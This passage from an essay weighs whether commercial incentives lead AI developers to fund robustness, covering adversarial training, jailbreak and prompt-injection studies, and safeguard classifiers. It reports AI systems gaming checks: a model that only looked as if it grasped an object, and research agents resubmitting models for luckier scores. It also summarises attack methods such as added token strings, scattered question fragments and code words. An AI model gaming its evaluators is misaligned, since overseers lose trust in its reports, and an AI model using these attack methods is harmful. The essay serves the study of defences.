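A large developer can partly solve this problem. If it serves all hundred companies and recovers 20% of their savings through higher fees, it will earn about $74 million from the $50 million project. In Tsoy's model, the developer's return on safety work also rises with the number of deployers, and if there are enough deployers, it may do all of the work itself. A market with a few large developers may therefore fund more shared research than one with many small ones.

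But the developer in this example would lose money if it could recover only 10% of the savings, and competition makes them harder to recover. If competitors copy the defence, the developer can no longer charge extra for it. Tsoy finds that competition between developers lowers fees without changing the investment that maximises profit, but in that extension each deployer benefits only from its own developer's safety work, so the result doesn't cover a discovery that rivals can copy.

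Keeping the defence secret would preserve the developer's advantage over competitors, but it would worsen the lemons problem by making it harder for customers to tell whether the defence works. People trust modern ciphers because experts have tried for decades to break the published designs, and a secret defence can't earn trust in this way.

### Does the incentive reach models used in training?

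Customers never see some of the models for which robustness may matter most. Developers often train a chatbot with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model. A weakness in the reward model can therefore make the chatbot worse even without an outside attack.

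In the online discussion of Gleave's essay, one commenter argued that commercial incentives and ordinary progress would probably be enough here. Developers can keep collecting human judgments while the main model is learning. When the main model starts to exploit a weakness in the reward model, people mark down the strange answers, and the reward model learns from the correction. It only has to be right about the answers the main model currently gives. The main effect of a fragile reward model is therefore that the developer needs more human feedback.

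If this is right, the incentive works very well. Suppose each round of human feedback costs $5 million, and a fragile reward model needs ten rounds where a more robust one needs two. Using the robust one would save the developer $40 million. The developer bears the whole cost of the weakness and is the only company that can fix it. The commenter added that simple models already have such weaknesses, so developers should encounter and solve the problem long before their systems become dangerous.

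Gleave agreed with part of this but doubted that the number of corrections would stay manageable. If people had to correct most of the bad answers one by one, the reward model would save them little work. He pointed out that adversarial training with practical amounts of computing power improves models but leaves them very vulnerable, and he saw no reason why corrections during ordinary training should do better. He expected the problem to become serious when developers train models to do much better than humans, because this takes many more training steps and people can't supply fresh judgments fast enough.

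They disagreed most about what happens if the reward model makes a mistake. The commenter thought the result would usually be a somewhat less useful model, which a developer would notice and want to fix. Gleave worried that even a temporary mistake could create a part of the main model that works against its developers' interests. Later corrections might remove that part, or might only make it harder to detect. The discussion included little direct evidence for either view.

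The commercial incentive seems strong if mistakes make the product visibly worse. A chatbot that produces gibberish will lose customers. But a main model may also learn answers that fool both the reward model and the people checking its answers. The essay mentions a system that learned to look as if it was grasping an object when it wasn't. Such an answer gets a high score from the reward model and may also please customers, so the developer sees no loss that it would pay to prevent. The commenter considered fooling people a separate problem from the reward model's robustness, but a developer's profits depend on noticing both.

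Developers could also change the training method so that it relies less on a robust reward model. They already penalise the main model for moving too far from its starting point, which limits how much it can exploit the reward model's mistakes. Gleave suggested a stricter method in which, after finding a weakness, the developer corrects the reward model, returns the main model to a version saved before it learned the bad behaviour, and resumes training. He expected this to need much more human feedback than the usual method and suggested using the slowdown as a measure of the robustness tax. A developer racing to release a product would have to accept this delay for a benefit that customers can't see.

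Similar pressure arises when a developer uses one model to check another for hidden faults at the end of training. Gleave expects companies to be reluctant to abandon a very expensive system over a single failed check. They are more likely to adjust the training and try again, and each attempt gives the system another chance to pass by exploiting a weakness in the checking model.

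## Does more compute and research make models harder to exploit?

The previous section had to assume how much protection each dollar buys. Several research groups have varied the resources used to build a defence and recorded how hard the resulting model was to attack. They mostly measure resources in compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed, which developers can buy at a known price.

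### How adversarial training works

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training, which teaches a model with attacked inputs, its standard form. For each picture x with label y, the developer does the following:

1. Make a small random change δ to the picture, within the limit on what an attacker may do.
2. Calculate for each colour value whether raising or lowering it would increase the model's error.
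3. Move every colour value a small step in the harmful direction.
4. Bring back any value that has moved beyond the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times.
6. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce its error on the altered picture.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to replacing δ with

clip(δ + α × sign(∇L(θ, x + δ, y))).

Here ∇L lists how quickly the error changes with each colour value, "sign" keeps only the direction of each change, α is the size of the step, and "clip" enforces the limit. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) use ten steps for each picture, and they say adversarial training therefore takes nine times as much compute as ordinary training.

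The model learns to resist only the changes that the search finds, so a poor search produces a fragile model. Mądry and colleagues tested their search by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. It found many different harmful changes, but almost all were about equally harmful, which suggested that other attacks based on the same kind of calculation wouldn't do much better. Their classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures, labelled 46% of the pictures correctly under attack. Larger networks withstood attacks better than small ones.

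### Where the robustness tax comes from

Adversarial training often makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues used an invented task to explain why this can happen.

A classifier has to predict whether a label is +1 or −1. One strong clue matches the label 95% of the time. The classifier also gets, say, 10,000 weak clues, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 if the label is +1 or −0.03 if the label is −1. A single weak clue barely helps, but the average of all 10,000 has the same sign as the label more than 99% of the time. A classifier trained in the ordinary way will therefore rely on the weak clues.

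Now suppose an attacker can change every clue by 0.06. This hardly affects the strong clue, which is always +1 or −1. But it moves the average of the weak clues to the wrong side, so a classifier that relies on them is wrong more than 99% of the time. A robust classifier has to ignore the weak clues, which limits its accuracy to 95%.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can escape this trade-off. If a classifier makes mistakes on a share e of ordinary examples, its accuracy under attack is at most 19 × e. (The 19 is 95% divided by 5%, from the reliability of the strong clue.)

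| Accuracy on ordinary examples | Highest possible accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 97% | 57% |
| 95% | 95% |

They found a similar pattern with real pictures. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 41.93% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 92.20% to 79.57%. When they limited the attacker to changes a quarter as large, ordinary accuracy fell only to 89.64%, and accuracy under attack was 69.92%. The loss of ordinary accuracy therefore depends on how strong an attacker the developer wants to resist.

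*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that real pictures don't work like the invented task, because pictures from different categories in the standard collections are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. It calls the trade-off "not intrinsic" and attributes it to the training methods.

If the paper is right, research could eventually remove the loss of accuracy that comes with defending a classifier. If the loss comes from the task itself, a company can only choose how much accuracy to give up for robustness. Later results give the paper some support. The best defended classifier that Bartoldson and colleagues trained gets 93.68% of ordinary pictures right, slightly more than the undefended classifier of 2018. But it needed far more compute and training data, and it is still less accurate than the best undefended classifiers of its time.

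### The compute needed for small pictures

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether CIFAR-10 remained unsolved simply because nobody had used enough compute. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million computer-generated pictures, and looked for a formula that predicted the results. For training pictures of perfect quality, one of their formulas is

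error = A / N^α + B / D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training pictures. The other letters are constants estimated from the training runs. A larger network reduces the first term and more pictures reduce the second, but E stays the same however much the developer spends.

The formula showed that earlier researchers had used their compute badly. The previous record-holding network was too large and had been trained on too few images. With the same compute, a network less than a third of its size improved accuracy under attack by about one percentage point, to 71.59%. With more compute, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71%, the 2024 record given earlier.

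But they predict that further progress will be slow and will stop at about 90%, which they estimate is roughly how well people do on these altered pictures. Getting one classifier of tiny pictures to that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips available in 2024. That is nearly a billion times the compute of their record model, which used a little over 10²¹ operations. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, it would cost about $1.3 trillion, more than five times what Gartner expects the world to spend on all information security in 2026.

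Any forecast that extends a trend this far could be badly wrong. This one also depends on training methods staying the same, and a better method might need far less compute. Bartoldson and colleagues themselves say that meaningful progress requires more efficient training methods and better network designs, not just larger versions of current ones.

They also found a flaw in the test. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled the record classifier, and judged that 727 no longer clearly showed what the label said. Some had become unrecognisable, and others now looked like something else, so the classifier's answer might have been right. Without those 727 pictures, the classifier's score rises from the official 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises from about 90% to 96%. The classifier still trails people by about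 17 points.

### Attack and defence in language models

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), a FAR.AI study that Gleave co-wrote, compares the two sides more directly. It tested attacks and defences on language models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were simple classifications, such as deciding whether an email is spam or whether a film review is positive, because these make it clear whether an attack has succeeded.

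The main attack adds ten tokens (short pieces of text) to the end of a message. It starts with arbitrary tokens and calculates which replacements are likely to increase the model's error. Then it tries some of them, keeps the best and repeats. Each repetition uses a known amount of compute, so the attacker's effort is easy to measure.

Without special training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest model in one family almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, a model with more than fifty times as many parameters as another was easier to fool.

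Adversarial training worked much better. In each round, Howe and colleagues altered a sample of messages to try to fool the model, added 200 of the altered messages to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 messages drawn from the pool and from ordinary examples. They strengthened the attack over time. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary messages usually stayed the same or improved, so the robustness tax on these tasks was mainly the cost of the extra training.

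These numbers overstate the protection, which depended on where the attacker put the text. The models had trained against text added at the end of a message. When the attacker inserted it slightly earlier, larger models kept most of their robustness, but smaller ones lost much of it. When the attacker put it at the beginning, no model resisted reliably. An attacker who knew how the developer had trained the model could get around the protection by moving the text.

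Howe and colleagues then calculated how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% chance of success against models with different amounts of adversarial training. For every model size, doubling the defender's compute less than doubled the compute the attacker needed, so attacks succeed more often if both sides double their compute.

The trend across model sizes was more hopeful. As models grew, the compute needed to attack them rose faster than the compute needed to defend them. If this continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more compute than defending it. But the largest model in this comparison had only about 12 billion parameters. Larger models also needed more compute to reach the same robustness, even though they learned from fewer examples.

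### What a dollar of defence costs the attacker

A company buying protection should care about how much the attacker's cost rises for each extra dollar it spends. Let D be the defender's spending and A the attacker's cost for one successful attack. A trend like the one Howe and colleagues found has roughly the form

A = c × D^s,

where c is a constant and s is the percentage rise in the attacker's cost when the defender spends 1% more. One more dollar of defence raises the attacker's cost by s × A / D dollars. If s is below 1, as it was for every model they tested, each further dollar adds less than the one before.

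The defence can then improve every year while attackers stay ahead. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that s is 0.5 and the defender doubles its spending every year, which raises the attacker's cost by 41% a year. If the gain from a successful attack doubles every year, because customers trust the system with more money, it grows faster than the attacker's cost.

| Years from start | Defence spending | Cost of a successful attack | Gain from a successful attack | Attacker's profit |
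|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 million | $1,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $4 million | $2,000 | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| 4 | $16 million | $4,000 | $32,000 | $28,000 |
| 6 | $64 million | $8,000 | $128,000 | $120,000 |

After six years, a successful attack costs eight times as much as it did at the start and old attacks fail, but attacking the model is 120 times as profitable. The developer could still truthfully say that its model has never been harder to exploit.

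An attack can become unprofitable even when s is below 1. If the gain from an attack grew by only 20% a year and the other assumptions stayed the same, the attacker's cost would overtake the gain during the fifth year. The result depends on how fast the gain grows as well as on how good the defence is.

The developer also has an advantage that this comparison leaves out, which is that it pays for adversarial training once and protects every copy of the model. An attacker may have to search for new text to add to each message, so an attack that is cheap to carry out once could be expensive to carry out a million times. But if the same added text works on many targets, the attacker can also spread the cost of finding it, and the developer loses most of this advantage.

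In practice, an attacker's costs fall suddenly when someone finds a better attack. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and others from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, found that most of twelve published defences failed against adaptive attacks. A company that had used the original tests of those defences to estimate its attackers' costs would have greatly overestimated them.

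### Letting the model think for longer

Developers can also let a model use more compute when it responds to a customer. A reasoning model works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers, and the developer can have it take more steps. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether this helped two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, resist attacks. They gave the models no adversarial training for these tests.

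In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked block of text controlled by the attacker. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, or give an answer one too high. In another test, the attacker hid instructions in a web page the model had to read. For most attacks of a given strength, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

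This result is promising because the developer didn't need to know what the attack would look like. Adversarial training requires the developer to choose the attacks in advance, and Zaremba and colleagues compare using it against jailbreaks to playing whack-a-mole.

Longer reasoning did much less to stop jailbreaks. Zaremba and colleagues gave an automated attacker a harmful request and up to 25 attempts to get useful information from the model. It usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. It often removed signs of bad intent, for instance by turning a request for help with avoiding detection into a general question about online privacy. A helpful answer to the new question may not break any rule, so Zaremba and colleagues blame a mismatch between the model's rules and the program that scored its answers. A model can use extra reasoning to apply a clear rule,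 but not to decide where the rule should be.

They also asked forty people to attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced.

| | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Share of successful prompts from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

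Attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. Each level's average comes from only twenty successful prompts, so the small differences between the middle levels mean little.

Suppose each attempt takes ten minutes and the attacker's time is worth $60 an hour. A successful attack then costs about $110 at the lowest level and $226 at the highest. If the extra reasoning adds one cent to the cost of each of a billion answers a year, the developer pays $10 million a year to make each successful attack $116 more expensive. That would deter pranksters but few serious criminals. The developer also has to pay for the extra reasoning when honest customers use the model, not only when attackers do.

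But longer reasoning also improves a model's ordinary answers, so customers may pay for it even if they never think about security. This is almost the reverse of a robustness tax, and it may be the best case for the profit argument, because companies can gain some robustness while trying to build a better product.

Attackers can respond by trying to make the model reason less. Zaremba and colleagues call this a "think less" attack and found that o1-mini was much more vulnerable to it than o1-preview. Developers can at least watch for answers produced with suspiciously little reasoning.

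Wu, Xiang and colleagues later found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) that smaller models with public parameters also became more robust when they reasoned for longer. But when attackers could see the intermediate steps, longer reasoning made the models consistently less robust. A developer that shows customers the full reasoning, perhaps to earn their trust, could lose the benefit.

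*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most if the model is already fairly robust, for instance because of adversarial training. The paper attributes this to models applying their security instructions better when an attack resembles something from their training. So a developer can't replace adversarial training with longer reasoning. But if it pays for both, each makes the other more valuable, and the returns on its security spending may diminish more slowly than the Gordon–Loeb formula assumes.

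### Can AI make the research cheaper?

Gleave's argument relies on automated research as well as larger budgets, and by August 2026 there was some direct evidence of what automated researchers could do. For *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built research agents from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and asked them to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller models.

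Two of the ten, giving in to jailbreaks and following prompt injections, were adversarial. The other eight, which include flattery, deception and social bias, can occur without an attacker.

For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote the code. It then trained the target model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and posted the result for the others. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities. They also banned the agents from copying the behaviour of a stronger model or training on the test questions.

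The score combined several tests, so a method had to improve on all of them. The jailbreak tests, for example, used three kinds of attack: adding a string of text, asking the model to play a character, and rewording the request. The agents usually gave the model more safety training and edited the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal.

On all ten problems, the agents' top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers were given seven of the problems, and each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of them. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

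Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could learn from failures. The best automated result was also the highest of roughly 150 scores for each problem, so some of its lead may be luck.

However, each agent cost only about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 one researcher would earn in eight hours. The $960 doesn't include the chips for training the target models.

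The cost of those chips limits how much automation can save. Suppose a research project spends half its budget on people and half on compute. If agents at $4 an hour replace all the people at $150 an hour, and need the same number of hours, labour costs fall by 97% but the total falls by only 49%. Even if the agents were free, the project would still cost half as much as before. To save more, the agents would have to find methods that need less compute, as Bartoldson and colleagues did on a small scale.

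It is also unclear how much the study shows about robustness. The agents improved scores on fixed collections of attacks, and nobody designed a new attack against the finished methods. Chen and colleagues also ran longer conversations in which another program tried to provoke bad behaviour, and the new methods usually did better in these too. But this was a general check on behaviour, and it did not search hard for weaknesses in a particular defence. Many defences of image classifiers looked good on fixed tests and then failed against adaptive attacks.

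Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often when an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. They excluded these attempts from the results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that even if agents are honest, automated research may contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and developers may then trust a safety measure that doesn't work. Human researchers have many times trusted robustness defences that didn't work, so producing plausible defences faster could make the problem worse unless testing speeds up too.

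Testing may be easier to automate than defence. An agent can prove that it has found an attack by showing that the attack works, whereas no number of failed attacks proves that a defence is safe. Developers could use such agents to find weaknesses before release and add the successful attacks to adversarial training. This would help with the shortage of strong automatic attacks to train against, which is one of the main obstacles for language models.

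Criminals can use the same agents. Zaremba and colleagues' automated attacker was a small reasoning model that read about each failed attempt and tried something else. It didn't need access to the target's parameters, so an outsider could run something similar against a commercial product. In the numerical example above, the defender's growing budget raised the cost of an attack by 41% a year. If automation made attacks 30% cheaper each year, the two effects would cancel out, and a successful attack would still cost about $1,000 after six years, despite a 64-fold increase in defence spending.

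Developers can run these agents before attackers do and with full access to the model, but attackers can wait for better agents. A model hardened in January may face attackers with much more capable agents in December. How much this matters depends on how often the developer can afford to test and retrain its models.

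## What have AI companies done to protect their products?

Developers try to make their models harder to fool and add safeguards that limit the damage when someone succeeds. They have less commercial reason to prevent jailbreaks, which mostly harm outsiders, than to prevent prompt injections, which mostly harm their own customers.

### Anthropic's safeguard classifiers

Anthropic uses classifiers to screen the inputs and outputs of its main models. It designed the best-known ones to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work on most harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. A single forbidden answer is of limited use to an amateur, who would need reliable help with many steps of a difficult process.

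Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic built the first version:

1. Write a "constitution", which lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It might permit explaining high-school chemistry but forbid helping someone purify restricted chemicals.
2. Have a language model write many requests and answers of each kind.
3. Translate and reword these examples, and disguise some of them as known jailbreaks.
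4. Train one classifier to judge users' requests and another to judge the main model's answers.

The second classifier estimates after every token how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. Customers can therefore read harmless answers as the model writes them. When someone invents a new attack, Anthropic can retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

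Anthropic first tested a prototype. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions with a single method, for a prize of up to $15,000. Nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One entry appeared to succeed, but only because a software error kept sending text after the classifier had flagged it. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be a practical product.

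Anthropic then trained a less restrictive version and tried 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on it. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the research, 86% of them worked on the unprotected model and 4.4% on the protected one. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Answering took 23.7% more computation.

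In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a protected model for a week, and 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. The system withstood the attacks for five days, but by the end four participants had got answers to all eight of the challenge's questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid out $55,000, or about $15 per hour of attempts.

The contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out if they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have watched for suspicious users and fixed the weaknesses they found.

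### The 2026 version

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set out to fix two weaknesses that further testing had revealed in the first design. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a harmful question through a harmless-looking text and have the main model put them together, or get the model to answer in code words, so the answer looked innocent to anyone who hadn't read the question. Both tricks were hard to catch because the original classifiers judged questions and answers separately.

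Anthropic replaced them with one classifier that reads each answer together with the conversation before it. This caught more attacks but cost 50% more to run, so Cunningham and colleagues looked for a cheap way to pick out suspicious conversations. They used a tool called a probe, which works on the long lists of numbers, known as activations, that the main model produces as it processes text. The probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the conversation is harmful. It adds almost nothing to the running cost because the main model has already calculated the activations.

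In the final system, the probe checks everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The system then makes its decision from a combined score,

0.55 × (probe's score) + 0.45 × (classifier's score).

Cunningham and colleagues hired people to attack each design using eight test questions. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

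| Design | Computing cost, relative to the first row | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Customers' requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole conversation | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

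The clearest improvement is in cost. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the computing cost of the main model, down from 23.7% for the 2025 version. At those rates, the safeguards would add about $10 million to every $1 billion spent on running the model, instead of $237 million.

The other improvements are less certain. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05% for the final system, but a later build of the old design refused only 0.073% of customers' requests. Testers found only one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts on the final system. They would have found about four at the old design's rate, so luck may explain part of the difference.

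Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Specialists outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the design that used a small classifier first, though they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

Jailbreaks that get past the classifiers can also make the main model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4, and its score on a difficult science test fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. A safeguard that forces attackers to use such methods reduces the harm even when it doesn't block the attack, although someone may find a method that weakens the model less.

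This work supports part of the profit argument. Cunningham and colleagues say that the cost and refusals of the first version limited its use in products, and within about a year Anthropic had made the protection far cheaper. But Sharma and colleagues did the original research to meet Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for developing and releasing powerful models. The classifiers are meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, whose victims would mostly be outsiders. Commercial pressure therefore explains the drop in cost better than it explains why Anthropic built the safeguards.

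### How long experts need to find a jailbreak

Tests of advanced models by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, provide a check on the companies' own results. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute's experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. But the time needed to find one for biological misuse rose about fortyfold between two models released six months apart.

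*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, describes an increase in the time an expert needed to jailbreak a model, from ten minutes for a weaker model to seven hours for a stronger one. At $150 an hour, the cost of the expert's time would rise from $25 to $1,050. The higher cost wouldn't stop a well-funded group, but an attacker without the skills might have trouble finding an expert willing to help.

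The protection also covers some kinds of misuse better than others. In one comparison, jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, while those for other harmful content took ten minutes. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies attributes the difference to companies' investment in protecting against a subset of misuse requests. He also found large differences between companies, whose latest models took from about 30 minutes to five hours to jailbreak.

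Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). If general progress made models robust by itself, the correlation should have been much stronger. Davies's results suggest that targeted spending helps, at least for the few dangers that companies take most seriously.

OpenAI also trains its main models to resist jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which automated attackers held long conversations with the model and changed tactics in response to its answers. If an attacker had 20 attempts, the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier OpenAI models, even though the attackers differed from those used in its training. OpenAI ran these tests without the classifiers that also protect the released product.

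### Open weights or weak incentives?

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, is much easier to jailbreak. It is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters and run a copy. *Security Stress Test*, a FAR.AI study (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), found that the model refused every harmful request made directly, but three simple jailbreaks succeeded on 98 to 100% of requests in every field tested, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism.

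One of the three was a prompt posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model. It still worked unchanged, and using it took about 15 minutes. The other two took about 45 and 150 minutes to develop. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, unlike Claude Opus 4 in Anthropic's tests.

Open weights make safeguards harder to enforce. DeepSeek can't fix copies people have already downloaded, and anyone running a copy can leave out the safeguard classifiers. Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

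But the FAR.AI researchers attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro through the company's official service. DeepSeek could have screened requests and answers there, as Anthropic does, and blocked the old public jailbreak. It may have had less reason to do so because the model's weights are open, and a criminal blocked from the service could download the model.

Closed models can be weak too. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would need to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. An automated toolkit combined known tricks into new attacks and tried several hundred thousand prompts.

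| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 ($24 for cyberattacks alone) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; more than $14,000 |

These are costs for a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's toolkit, and an expert could probably do better. FAR.AI also tested versions of Anthropic's classifiers for the company, so it isn't fully independent of one of the top performers. Still, a difference of more than a hundredfold is too large to dismiss, and the two weak models are not open-weight.

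The companies' wealth doesn't explain the differences either. Google could easily afford Anthropic's safeguards, and FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against. More likely, some developers gave this problem a higher priority than others, perhaps because of their own safety policies, concern for their reputation or expected regulation. A profitable developer has the money to prevent jailbreaks, but it can neglect them for a long time if most of the harm falls on strangers.

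### How often do prompt injections succeed?

OpenAI's spending fits the stronger commercial incentive to prevent prompt injections. It built GPT-Red, a model that attacks other models by sending a prompt and using the response to revise its next attempt. OpenAI says it trained GPT-Red with as much compute as it used for some of its largest runs of post-training, the later stage of training in which a developer shapes a model's behaviour. It then uses GPT-Red's attacks to train its commercial models. This is adversarial training again, but with an automated attacker that can keep supplying new attacks in ordinary language.

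OpenAI reports large gains in resisting attacks that hide instructions in outside content to divert an agent from the user's request. In GPT-Red's tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, compared with 96.23% before, so the share that succeeded fell to about one eighteenth of its earlier level.

OpenAI also tests what it calls direct prompt injection, in which users themselves try to override the developer's instructions. Astra resisted 99.99% of these attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) found the same pattern for the previous model, which failed more often when attacks arrived through tools and outside content. This weakness is more worrying for customers, because an honest user can't avoid it by typing carefully.

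These results may make Astra look safer than it is. OpenAI trained it against GPT-Red and then tested it with GPT-Red's evaluations, so an attacker with very different methods might do better. Attackers can also try more than once. If an attack succeeds with probability q each time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 0.21% chance of success, 200 attempts would have a 34% chance of succeeding at least once, whereas success would be almost certain at the earlier rate of 3.77%.

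Real attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reports results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, including a test in which the model operated a computer through its screen display and had extra time to reason. Without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of ten would have succeeded 86% of the time. Some situations must therefore be much easier to exploit than others, and repeating an attack helps less in the difficult ones.

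Anthropic's added safeguards cut the chance that an attack would succeed within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same kind of attack never succeeded in 200 attempts, even without added safeguards.

A customer therefore needs to know which setting the model will work in as well as which model it is. The Anthropic and OpenAI results can't be compared directly, because the models had different tasks and faced different attackers. Anthropic has released more models since Opus 4.6, so 57.1% may not be the current rate for its products.

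### Can prompt injection be fully solved?

In December 2025 both OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that prompt injection probably can't ever be fully solved. In discussing Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams aimed at people, which have never disappeared. It planned to keep finding new attacks itself and training its models to resist them.

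The NCSC explained the difficulty by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. If a website inserts a visitor's text directly into a database command, a visitor could type part of a command and make the database reveal or delete its records. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

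Language models have no such boundary between instructions and other text, and training can only make them more likely to treat the two differently. The NCSC concluded that prompt injection may never be preventable the way SQL injection is. It advised organisations to reduce the damage an attack could do, and to consider not using a language model where they couldn't accept the remaining risk.

According to Lang (2026), OpenAI's March 2026 account of ChatGPT's defences treated prompt injection like social engineering attacks on employees. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* goes further, arguing that developers can block particular attacks as they discover them, but that general protection is impossible with today's language models.

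These statements are about complete protection, so they don't contradict the gains OpenAI reports. A company can profit from a model that resists 99.79% of attacks, just as a bank can profit despite some fraud. But an organisation that couldn't survive a single successful attack would need protection that doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

Companies often limit what an agent can access and do. A travel assistant might be able to search for flights but not pay for them, or read a calendar but not the user's email.

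In October 2025 Meta proposed a "Rule of Two" for deciding when such limits are necessary. An agent should have no more than two of these properties in a single session:

- It processes content from people the user may not trust.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or send information outside.

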